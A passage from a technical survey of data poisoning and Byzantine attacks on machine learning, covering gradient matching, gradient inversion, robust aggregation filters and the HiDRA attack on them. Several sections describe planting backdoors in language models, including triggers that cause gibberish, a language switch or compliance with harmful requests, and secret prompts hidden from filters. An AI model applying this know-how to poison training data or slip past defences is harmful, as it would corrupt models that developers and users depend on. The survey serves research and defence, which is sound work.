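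The attacker starts with a network already trained on clean data and computes $g_{\text{target}}$, the gradient that the target picture would produce with the false label. It then picks some training images from the class it wants the target to join, and adjusts their pixels to minimise

$$1-\frac{\big\langle g_{\text{target}},\,\sum_i g_i\big\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{target}}\rVert\,\big\lVert\sum_i g_i\big\rVert},$$

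where $g_i$ is the gradient of altered image $i$. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two directions. No single image has to match. If $g_{\text{target}}$ is (3, 2) and two altered images have gradients (4, −1) and (1, 4), their cosine similarities are only 0.67 and 0.74, but their average, (2.5, 1.5), has a similarity of 0.999. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, typically 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels, so the images still pass a quick inspection.

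Geiping and colleagues proved that if the full training gradient keeps a positive cosine similarity with the target's gradient, and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss on the false label. The attacker can't guarantee that the similarity stays positive, because the images are optimised for one set of parameters and the victim's network passes through many others. In a test on CIFAR-10, though, the similarity stayed positive on average throughout training with the altered images, and was negative without them.

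With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 16 levels, the attack succeeded in 90% of newly trained networks. On a stricter benchmark with a limit of 8 levels, it succeeded 45% of the time on the same type of network, while four earlier attacks never did. In another test, randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which is standard practice, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 33%. Simulating the cropping and flipping while preparing the altered images raised it to 91%.

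The attack also worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of them by up to 8 levels was enough for an 80% success rate, and preparing the images took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The attack was less successful against Google's commercial training service, where the false label was among the model's top five predictions in all five attempts but ranked first only once.

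Defences that look for unusual training examples did little better than guessing, because the altered images were distributed like clean ones. Training with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, brought the attack's success rate below 15% only when it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. Lee and colleagues later included gradient matching in the tests of their robust rule, RandEigen.

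### An equivalence for convex models

Gradient matching changes one prediction. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in one form of federated learning, poisoned data can achieve everything a vector attack can if every participant's loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl).

In this form, participant $k$ trains its own model $\theta_k$, and a shared model $\rho$ ties the participants together. The system minimises

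$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(L_k(\theta_k)+\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_k\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on participant $k$'s data and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shared model and the individual models attract each other. The best $\rho$ is the plain average of the individual models. The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate and hostile vectors that settle down to a limit. Finally, it assumes that a participant who supplies enough examples labelled according to some model will end up with that model. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

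Under these assumptions, a vector attack can drive the shared model to a chosen target if and only if a poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. One direction is easy to prove, because an attacker who chooses vectors directly can send the ones a poisoned dataset would produce. The other takes three steps, which a one-parameter model can illustrate.

Suppose three honest participants have so much data that their models stay at 0, and the attacker wants the shared model to be 1. When the shared model is at 1, each honest participant contributes a gradient of $2\lambda(1-0)=2\lambda$, so a successful vector attack has to settle at $-6\lambda$ to cancel them. To find the individual model that would honestly produce that vector, the attacker solves $2\lambda(1-\theta)=-6\lambda$ and gets $\theta=4$. It then labels many ordinary examples as a model with parameter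 4 would. The system learns 4 from them, and the shared model becomes the average of 0, 0, 0 and 4, which is 1.

The theorem puts no limit on how much data this takes. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that one example is always enough, but its features grow in proportion to the number of participants and its label in proportion to the square of that number. An attacker who wants features of ordinary size needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of participants.

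In a test that trained a simple linear classifier on MNIST, ten honest participants held 60,000 images. The attacker wanted the classifier to label every digit as the next one up, and succeeded with 2,000 fabricated images. But those images had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version of the attack with valid pixels needed far more images.

The equivalence theorem also implies that if no vector attack can reach a target, no dataset can either. One defence replaces the squared distance in the system's formula with the plain distance, which makes the shared model the geometric median of the individual models. The vector attack failed against this defence on MNIST. Known limits on robust training also apply to poisoned data. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, no method can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the honest average will be less than a ninth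 of the largest disagreement between honest participants.

Farhadkhani and colleagues presented the theorem as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had called vector attacks unrealistic in large systems. The answer holds only for convex models, and only if the attacker can supply as much data as it needs. The theorem does not cover deep networks because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so data can never determine a single set of parameters. It can still cover a network's last layer if the operator keeps the other layers fixed, though the attacker would have to find inputs that produce the right signals in that layer.

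### Turning hostile gradients into images

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested experimentally how far the equivalence extends to neural networks. Earlier comparisons had been unfair to data attacks because a vector attacker could respond at every step, while a data attacker had to prepare everything in advance. The new experiments let both attackers respond at every step.

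In their threat model, the attacker sees the network's current parameters at every step and knows the aggregation rule and the training method. It can't see the honest examples in the current batch, but it estimates the honest average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of each coordinate using its own images from the same source. It then adds new examples to the batch, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. Each must be a valid image with one of the ten labels.

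To make these examples, the attacker borrows a technique from privacy research called *gradient inversion*, which reconstructs private training images from the gradients they produced. The attacker first computes the vector it would like to send. For *A Little Is Enough*, this is $\mu-z\sigma$, where a search finds the $z$ that changes the server's output most. It then adjusts the pixels of $p$ poisoned images to minimise

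$$\Big\lVert\,\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}g_i-(\mu-z\sigma)\Big\rVert^2,$$

and cuts any pixel that leaves the valid range back to the nearest allowed value. In privacy research a solution must exist, because real images produced the gradient. Here there may be none, and the attacker settles for the closest match it can find.

Bouaziz and colleagues attacked a network of 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and ran each test four times. With plain averaging and stochastic gradient descent, every vector attack reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing, even at $\varepsilon=1\%$. The most effective data attack by far used images imitating *A Little Is Enough*, which made training diverge in three of the four runs at $\varepsilon=1\%$. Images meant to reverse the gradient, or to turn the average at right angles to it, slowed training only slightly, if at all.

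The name of the successful attack is somewhat misleading under a plain average. A larger $z$ always changes the average more, so the search stops only at its upper limit, and the attacker may be aiming for a very large shift.

Multi-Krum restricts the size of the shift. Even so, when set to tolerate 10% attackers, it accepted 91% of the poisoned images in a test where they made up 5% of each batch, and accuracy fell drastically. It rejected almost all the images meant to reverse the gradient until the attackers' share exceeded 10%. The images it accepted didn't always do damage, though, and Bouaziz and colleagues concluded that Multi-Krum made training more robust overall.

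Data attacks were weakest compared with vector attacks when the server used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The table shows the best accuracy the model reached during training with plain averaging, for the two versions of *A Little Is Enough*.

| Hostile share | Vector attack (%) | Data attack (%) | Passes through the data to reach the best accuracy, data attack |
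|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 66.3 | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 66.3 | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 65.7 | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 62.1 | 22 |

Adam removes most of the advantage of sending a very long gradient. It stopped the data attack but not the vector attack, which suggests that the poisoned images had done much of their damage through gradient length and could control direction only roughly. The slower training still costs money for an operator who pays for computing time. Adam also isn't a dependable defence, because two of the data attacks reduced a small vision transformer trained with it to guessing, though only at higher hostile shares.

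Attacks using images with unrestricted pixel values did the most damage, those using valid images did less, and those using images almost identical to real photographs did the least. Keeping the best version of the model saved during training also limited the harm, but the attack at 1% still significantly reduced that version's accuracy.

### Poisoning a dataset only once

In the journal version, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) call their threat model impractical for now. An attacker who posts images on the web must post them before training starts, without seeing the network's parameters. Each image has a different gradient every time training returns to it, because the parameters have changed. An image that produced the desired vector at step 100 may produce a harmless one at step 10,000.

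The 1% figure also understates how much the attacker supplies. Training passed through the data 50 times, and the attacker made new images for every batch, so a full run used about half as many different poisoned images as there are honest ones.

Untargeted attacks that poison a dataset once have done much less damage to neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu designed one of the strongest in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). Their attacker knows the training data, the type of network and the training procedure. It trains a second network to generate all the poisoned images together, and at each step it calculates how changing those images would change the victim's trained parameters. The attacker then adds poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set, and the victim trains a network from scratch.

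| Model and data | Clean accuracy (%) | After false labels (%) | After the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35 | 90.83 | 89.56 |
| Simple neural network, MNIST | 98.04 | 97.99 | 96.54 |
| Image network, MNIST | 99.13 | 99.12 | 98.02 |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44 | 68.99 | 65.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 94.79 | 89.41 |

In the last result, ResNet-18's error rate more than doubled, from 5% to 10.6%. But the model remained useful, and the attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. False labels alone barely affected the neural networks. Bouaziz and colleagues mention a later attack that poisons the data once and does more damage, but it requires poisoning at least 80% of the training data.

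Gradient matching also poisons the data only once, yet it works when a small fraction of a per cent is poisoned, because less of the training data counteracts it. An untargeted attacker has to stop the network from learning patterns that thousands of clean examples reinforce at every pass, whereas few clean examples affect how the network classifies one particular target image.

### How model size helps the poisoner

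An operator who trains on a central computer can apply a robust rule to the gradients of individual examples. Hoang examined how well this protects linear and logistic regression as the number of parameters, $d$, grows. Hoang's theorem covers the geometric median and a limit on each gradient's length, and assumes that honest examples' features are equally likely to point in any direction.

Let $H$ be the number of honest examples and $P$ the number of poisoned ones. Hoang proved that if

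$$d\;\ge\;169\left(\frac{H}{P}\right)^2,$$

and the dataset is large enough, then for any model the attacker chooses, there almost certainly exist poisoned examples that make training stop at that model if it gets there.

To attack the geometric median, the attacker generates features that look exactly like honest ones and labels them as the chosen model would. The $P$ poisoned examples have no error at that model, so their gradients are all zero. Every gradient pulls on the geometric median with the same force, counted here as 1, so the median stays at zero as long as the combined pull of the honest gradients is no greater than $P$.

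In these models, an honest gradient is a multiple of the example's features, so its direction is largely random. With many parameters, almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to the useful one, and the honest pulls mostly cancel. Hoang showed that the average pull is at most $12/\sqrt d$, so the total is at most $12H/\sqrt d$. Adding a small margin for random variation gives $P\ge 13H/\sqrt d$, which is the theorem's condition in another form.

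If 1% of the examples are poisoned, $H/P$ is about 100 and the theorem applies to models with at least 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models of that size are highly insecure if they train on data from the web. It is less certain that this holds in practice, because the theorem also requires at least $6{,}272\,d\ln d$ honest examples, or about 150 billion at that size. The constant may be this large because of the proof technique and not the problem itself. The theorem also shows only that training would stay at the attacker's model once it got there, not that it would get there.

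The underlying argument is more persuasive than the constants. As the number of parameters grows, each honest example carries less useful information, while an attacker who chooses the features can make all the poisoned examples push the model in the same direction. Hoang estimates that such an attacker is $\sqrt d$ times as harmful as one who only changes labels, and objects to using false labels as the standard test of a defence. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Hoang found that using fewer features can improve a model under attack, though it also limits what the model can learn. The extension to neural networks is informal.

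### A backdoor from 250 documents

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of it, attacking a larger model would take more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage.

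They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of them at random through the training text and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

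The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents showed an increase of over 200. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in training for all sizes, once the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

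A second set of experiments used a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same held for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The backdoor used at this stage made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

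The earlier rough model of a fading backdoor, in which honest training removes a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift, helps to explain this. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so $r$ is small and the shifts from poisoned documents add up even when many clean steps separate them. The English-to-German backdoor did weaken slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, so $r$ isn't zero. Larger models receive more clean training between poisoned documents, but they also learn more from each example, and these effects may roughly offset each other.

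The experiments cover a 20-fold range of model sizes, but the largest model is small compared with the leading commercial ones. The backdoors are also simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in pretraining survive later safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and Loughridge, 2026) studies more dangerous backdoors, including one meant to let an attacker run code remotely through an AI agent.

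### Text that never contains the secret

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can teach a language model secret responses to secret prompts without including either in the training text. An operator who searches for strange phrases might therefore miss the poisoned documents. The method uses gradients to design the text, which applies the idea behind gradient matching to language, since the designed text stands in for the examples that the attacker leaves out.

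Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the training text, and the models did no worse on standard benchmarks. Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. The owner gives a suspect model the secret prompts and checks its responses. In their tests, the probability of a match this good occurring by chance was below $10^{-55}$. The same technique could plant a harmful response, and a filter that looks for the trigger or the harmful text would find neither.

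### Why a small ε can be enough

The guarantees for robust rules limit the bias at each step in terms of $\varepsilon$. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, $\varepsilon$ was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ by share of tokens. At that value, the error that no rule can avoid in one coordinate, about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, is 0.0013σ. The backdoor still worked, although a defender relying on that figure would have expected the attack to be negligible.

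Part of the problem is that the overall share of poisoned documents doesn't show how they are spread across training steps. If a run uses 200 million documents and averages the vectors from 1,000 of them at each step, it takes 200,000 steps. 250 poisoned documents can appear in at most 250 of those steps, where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1%, and it is zero in the rest.

Even the share of poisoned examples within each step is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor works. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batches, the model had to see more of them before the backdoor worked. Packing raises $\varepsilon$, and therefore the bias, in the affected steps, but it leaves fewer steps in which the model can learn from the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of successive poisoned steps is what matters, though they haven't tested this directly.

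For untargeted attacks, the share of poisoned data remains a better measure than the number of poisoned examples, because clean examples counteract poisoned ones. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks on a classifier for 1s and 7s became weaker as the training set grew, even though poisoned images stayed at 3% and so grew in number. Doubling the clean data should therefore give an operator some protection against an attacker trying to ruin the model. The extra data may give almost no protection against a backdoor, and if it comes from the open web, it also gives the attacker more places to plant the 250 documents.

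## Filters whose guarantee does not weaken with dimension (2016–2023)

Attackers who shift an average far enough to matter also raise the variance of the vectors in the direction of the shift. A server can therefore detect the attack by finding the direction of largest variance, even if every hostile vector looks ordinary in each coordinate. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to design the first efficient algorithms whose error doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced versions that need far fewer samples and tolerate more attackers.

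### From variance to bias

Suppose attackers control a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the vectors and shift the average by $\delta$ in some direction. Since they supply only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the average, their vectors have to lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ out in that direction. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that this adds at least

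$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance, to a close approximation. Let $\sigma^2$ be the largest variance of the honest vectors. If 10% of the vectors shift the average by 2σ, they must lie about 20σ out and add about 40σ² to a variance that should be at most σ².

The exact figure is slightly lower, because the hostile vectors also pull the average towards themselves. If they all lie at the same point, a distance $D$ from the honest average, the total variance in that direction is at most

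$$(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2.$$

Suppose the server accepts any set of vectors whose largest variance is below 9σ², a threshold that theoretical analyses often use. With 10% attackers, the condition is $0.9\sigma^2+0.09D^2\le 9\sigma^2$, so $D$ can be at most 9.5σ, and the average shifts by a tenth of that, or 0.95σ. For any $\varepsilon$, the bias is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(8+\varepsilon)}{1-\varepsilon}}\approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for small }\varepsilon.$$

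This formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. Attackers can't gain by spreading out, because their scatter uses up part of the permitted variance. If attackers send 1% of the vectors, those vectors can lie 28σ out but shift the average by only 0.28σ.

### Why all directions matter

*A Little Is Enough* shifts every coordinate by about one standard deviation (σ). A rule that checks coordinates separately can't distinguish this shift from noise. But in a network of 320,000 parameters, the shifts combine to move the vector 566σ along one diagonal direction. If the honest noise is independent across coordinates, honest vectors have a standard deviation of only σ along that diagonal. If 10% of the participants were attackers, they would add 28,800σ² to the variance in that direction, thousands of times the threshold.

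The server can find the direction of largest variance without trying each direction, because it is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. An older estimator, the *Tukey median*, is a point that lies close to the median of the vectors when they are projected onto any line. Its error doesn't grow with $d$ either, but it is NP-hard to compute, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in $d$.

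The server also doesn't need to find every hostile vector. Diakonikolas and Kane note that attackers who place their vectors far out in random directions may be impossible to tell from honest participants, but the effects of those vectors on the average largely cancel. The filter only has to remove vectors that shift the average in the same direction.

### The filter step by step

The filter starts by giving every vector the same weight, and then repeats four steps:

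1. Compute the weighted average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix, and find the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most.
2. If the variance along $v$ is below the threshold, return $\mu$ and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the average along that direction, $\tau_i=\langle v,\,x_i-\mu\rangle^2$.
4. Multiply each vector's weight by $1-\tau_i/\tau_{\max}$, rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and return to step 1.

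The vector with the highest score loses all its weight, so the process has to end.

In a small example, the honest contributions are (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), whose largest variance is 4, and the hostile one is (−27, −18). The largest variance of all five is 211, above the threshold of 36. The hostile vector scores 832, and the honest ones score between 20 and 100. After one round, the hostile vector has no weight and the honest vectors keep between 88 and 98% of theirs. The largest variance is now about 4, below the threshold, so the server returns the weighted average, (2.95, 1.95), a bias of 0.07 from the honest average of (3, 2).

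An attacker who knows the threshold would send (−7, −8) instead. The largest variance is then 35.2, so the server accepts every vector and returns (1, 0), a bias of 2.83. The coordinate-wise median would have a bias of only 1.41, so with two coordinates the filter can do worse than the rule it is meant to replace. The filter's advantage comes when $d$ is large, because the median's worst-case error grows with $d$ and the filter's doesn't.

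The filter inevitably takes some weight from honest vectors, but it takes more from hostile ones. Suppose 10% of the vectors are hostile and the variance has just reached 9σ². Honest vectors can account for at most 1.71σ² of that, or 19%, including the effect of the displaced average. Hostile vectors account for the rest, which is at least 81%. Because the filter removes weight in proportion to the scores, hostile vectors lose at least four times as much weight as honest ones and run out long before the honest majority does.

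Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a randomized version of the filter. The server draws a random number between zero and the highest score and removes every vector that scores above it. This often removes several vectors at once, so on real datasets it usually finishes in a few rounds. DnC, the defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested in 2021, belongs to the same family of filters.

*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) proposed the *no-regret* variant, which lowers the weights more gradually and caps each one at $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$. This is the weight each honest vector would have if the server had removed exactly the hostile ones. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, the cap is 1/80.

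### What the honest vectors have to be like

The server needs a reasonable estimate of σ². If its estimate is four times too high, attackers can cause about twice as much bias. If the estimate is far too low, the filter discards honest vectors. Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating σ² from a small set of clean examples.

The honest vectors also have to remain representative after the filter has removed some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set *stable* if removing any fraction $\varepsilon$ of its vectors barely changes the average or the variance in any direction. A limit on the variance guarantees most of this. If a tenth of the honest vectors lay more than about 3.2σ from the average in some direction, they would push the variance above its limit of σ². A tenth of the vectors therefore can't all lie that far out, so removing any tenth can't move the average far.

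The requirement on the number of vectors is harder to meet. When honest vectors have bounded variance, Diakonikolas and Kane require about $d/\varepsilon$ vectors to make stability likely, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $d = 320{,}000$ parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for 10% attackers, that is 3.2 million vectors per step.

With fewer vectors than coordinates, the largest variance in any direction grows with the number of coordinates, $d$. Suppose 80 honest participants send vectors of 1,000 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Eighty vectors can vary in at most 79 directions, so the total variance of 1,000 is divided among those 79, and at least one has a variance of at least about 12.7. A server with a threshold of 9 would discard honest vectors even with no attackers present. It therefore has to set a higher threshold, which lets attackers shift the average further.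 The bias is still of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the honest spread, but only if that spread is measured on the vectors the server receives.

### Why no rule can do much better

The earlier example of ten participants who sent eight zeros, a 9 and a −9 showed that, with 10% attackers, an error of 0.35σ is unavoidable even in a single coordinate. The filter's limit of 0.95σ is less than three times that for vectors of any dimension. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves the same limit for federated learning, allowing the server unlimited computing power and any number of training rounds.

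The limit of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ depends on honest participants occasionally sending extreme values, which attackers can imitate or hide. If honest values follow a bell curve, extreme values are rarer and the limit falls to order $\varepsilon$. Two bell curves with standard deviation σ and centres 0.28σ apart overlap so much that attackers who control 10% of the values can fill in the difference. The server then receives the same distribution whichever curve is the honest one, so its error must be at least 0.14σ in one of the two cases. Attackers with 10% of the values can move the median of a bell curve by at most this same amount, so in one coordinate the median is already as good as possible.

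In high dimensions, efficient filters come close to this lower limit, with an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Leaving out constants, that is 0.02σ when 1% of participants are attackers, compared with 0.1σ for an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. But to achieve the smaller error, the server has to know the variance of the honest vectors in every direction, which an operator training a neural network is unlikely to know.

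### From statistics to training

The original algorithms estimate a single average from independent samples. Training is harder to analyse because each model depends on earlier averages, which attackers have already influenced. *Securing Distributed Machine Learning in High Dimensions* (Su and Xu, 2018) dealt with this by proving that the filter works for all possible parameter values at once. The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss surface and lets the attacker take over different participants in each round.

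The earlier theorem, for the geometric median of batch averages, gives an error of order $\sqrt{dq/N}$, where $q$ is the number of hostile participants and $N$ is the total number of examples. The filter reduces this to $\sqrt{q/N}+\sqrt{d/N}$. Suppose 10,000 participants hold 100 examples each, 100 of them are hostile, and the model has $d=10{,}000$ parameters. Leaving out constants, the earlier error is 1 and the filter's is 0.11, of which 0.10 would remain without any attackers.

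Zhu and colleagues obtained a similar result assuming only that the gradients have bounded variance in every direction. In their theorem, the error caused by the attackers is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/s}$, where $s$ is the number of examples per participant and $\sigma$ now describes the gradients of single examples. Quadrupling each participant's data halves this error. More rounds don't remove it, because participants keep using the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof that momentum reduces the error to zero depends on the assumption of fresh randomness in every round.

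### Cutting the vectors into blocks

The filter's covariance matrix has $d^2$ entries, which is a practical problem for neural networks. For 320,000 parameters, the matrix has about 100 billion entries and would take up some 400 gigabytes. Zhu and colleagues therefore split each layer's parameters into blocks of 1,000, ran the filter on each block separately, and had the server join the filtered averages end to end. A network of this size has about 320 blocks, whose matrices have 320 million entries in total. A participant can lose its weight in one block and keep it in another. The limit on the bias attackers can add also applies to each block separately, a weakness that the HiDRA attack later exploited.

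A block of 1,000 coordinates is still long enough to reveal many small coordinated shifts. If 20% of participants lower every coordinate by 1σ, their vectors shift by about 32σ along the block's diagonal, which adds 160σ² to the variance in that direction.

Zhu and colleagues trained image networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 participants, 20 of them hostile. They used six attacks:

- Fang and colleagues' attacks on Krum and on the trimmed mean
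- inner product manipulation
- model replacement
- the split-trigger backdoor
- Bhagoji and colleagues' boosted attack

Filtering and no-regret performed well against all six attacks, while every older rule in the comparison failed against at least one. Krum and the version of Bulyan built on it lost accuracy under the attack designed for Krum. The trimmed mean failed against the attack designed for it and against the boosted attack, which also succeeded against the median and the other versions of Bulyan. In a separate test on MNIST, both new rules still worked with 40% attackers. No-regret broke down only at 50%, although its theoretical guarantee covers only up to a third attackers.

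This is good evidence that the filters stop attacks designed for other rules. But the attacks tested did not include *A Little Is Enough*, min-max or the rare-input backdoors, and none was tailored to the filters. Choudhary and colleagues later found that earlier untargeted attacks by 20% of participants reduced performance by less than 5% under strong rules.

The tests have two other limitations. The researchers divided the data among participants at random, so the filters were never tested on honest participants whose data differed greatly. The tests also used only 100 participants, while the theory requires thousands for blocks of this length, so the theorem doesn't explain why the filters worked.

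The timing of the filter also matters. *Sever* (2019) trains the model until it converges, filters out suspicious participants, and trains again. It failed to stop the boosted attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests on MNIST.

Like the median, filters normally conflict with secure aggregation. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining them with bucketing, so that cryptography can hide everything except each group's sum, but the bucketed versions of both filters performed worse in their experiments.

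### When attackers are the majority

A filter alone can't identify the honest average if attackers control most of the participants. If only 20% are honest, attackers can form four other groups of the same size, each consistent with a different average. The server then has five equally plausible averages and needs outside information to choose among them.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, give the server a small set of clean examples that the attacker hasn't seen. The server first filters the received vectors until only a few directions, fewer than some number $p$, still have suspiciously large variance. It then takes the $p$ directions of largest variance and uses the gradient of its clean examples there. In all other directions it uses the average of the remaining vectors:

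$$\hat\mu=P\,x_0+(I-P)\,\mu,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean gradient, $\mu$ is the average after filtering, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those $p$ directions.

The server needs far less clean data if it uses the clean gradient only where necessary. A gradient computed from 50 examples has a typical error of $\sigma\sqrt{d/50}$, where σ is the spread of single-example gradients in one direction. For the network that Liu and colleagues trained on MNIST, which has about 25,000 parameters, the error is over 22σ. If the server uses the clean gradient in only 41 directions, the smallest number their theorem allows when 20% of participants are honest, the clean gradient contributes an error of only 0.9σ. Liu and colleagues proved that the method's total error has no factor of $\sqrt d$ if there are enough participants, and that no method can reduce this error by more than a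 constant factor.

In the experiments, 400 of 500 participants were hostile and the server had 50 clean examples. On an artificial regression problem with 20 parameters, the new method did about as well as two earlier methods that use clean data. It did better than both with 50 parameters, and its lead was clearer with 100. It also generally did best on MNIST, though by only a small margin when 20% of participants were hostile.

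The attackers in these tests sent only random noise or reversed gradients and didn't try to exploit the method. Clean data alone does not guarantee protection against more sophisticated attacks, as PoisonedFL's success against FLTrust showed.

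## The HiDRA attack on those filters, and the reply (2023 onwards)

Filtering and no-regret stopped all six attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried on them. However, these tests used simplified versions that filter each block of 1,000 coordinates separately, so they limit the bias only within each block. HiDRA, an attack that Choudhary and colleagues published in December 2023, adds the maximum bias allowed in every block at once.

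### The attack on one block

The filter accepts any set of vectors whose largest variance is below its threshold, $\xi$, so the attacker looks for the most harmful vector that stays just under it. In each block, the attacker computes the honest average $\mu$, and every hostile participant sends

$$x=\mu-D\,\frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert},\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{\xi-\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2}},$$

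where $\sigma^2$ is the largest honest variance in the block. All the hostile vectors therefore lie at one point, a distance $D$ from the honest average in the direction of zero. Moving the average towards zero takes away what the model would have learned from the step, and moving it past zero makes the model worse.

With 10% attackers and a threshold of 9σ², $D$ is 9.4σ and the bias is a tenth of that, 0.94σ. The filter can let through a bias of at most 0.95σ, so no attack could do much better within a single block.

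The usual honest contributions are (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3). Their average is (3, 2) and their largest variance is 4, while the filter's threshold is 36. The attacker sends (−8.5, −5.7). The largest variance of all five vectors is about 34, so the filter accepts them and returns their average, (0.7, 0.46). This points in almost exactly the same direction as the honest average but is less than a quarter as long.

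### Adding up the blocks

Different blocks contain different coordinates, so their biases combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the bias is $b$ in each of $c$ blocks, the total is

$$\sqrt{c\,b^2}=b\sqrt c .$$

A million coordinates make 1,000 blocks, which raises the bias from 0.95σ in each block to about 30σ overall. Since the block size is fixed, the number of blocks grows with $d$ and the bias grows with $\sqrt d$, so a strong rule applied in blocks is weak by the usual definition.

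The attack does damage because the honest average is also spread over the blocks. Suppose the average has a length of 20σ, divided evenly among 1,000 blocks, so that each block holds 0.63σ of it. An attacker who could move the whole vector by only 0.95σ would shorten the average by about 5%, whereas one who can move each block by 0.95σ can reverse the average in every block.

A check on the whole vector would expose this attack. Suppose four honest participants train a model with four parameters, split into two blocks, and send (5, 4, 4, 1), (1, 0, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5, 4) and (2, 3, 1, 0). Each block contains the same four pairs as before, so the attacker sends (−8.5, −5.7, −8.5, −5.7) and passes both block checks. The largest honest variance of the whole vectors is 5, so the threshold would be 45. The attack raises the variance along its own direction to about 65, so the filter would remove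 it. In the case with a million coordinates, the hostile vectors lie 300σ from the honest average. If the honest noise in different blocks is independent, the hostile vectors add about 8,100σ² to the variance in one direction, which is 900 times the threshold.

This comparison assumes that there are enough participants to keep the honest variance at σ² in every direction. With few participants, the whole-vector check gains much less. If 90 honest participants send independent noise with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, the largest variance in the vectors the server receives is about

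$$\Big(1+\sqrt{d/90}\Big)^2,$$

which is 19 for a block of 1,000 coordinates and 11,300 for a vector of a million. If the server allows nine times these values, HiDRA can cause a bias of about 130 against the block filter, while the best attack on a whole-vector filter can cause about 100. Checking the whole vector therefore helps a great deal only if the threshold also stays close to the honest variance.

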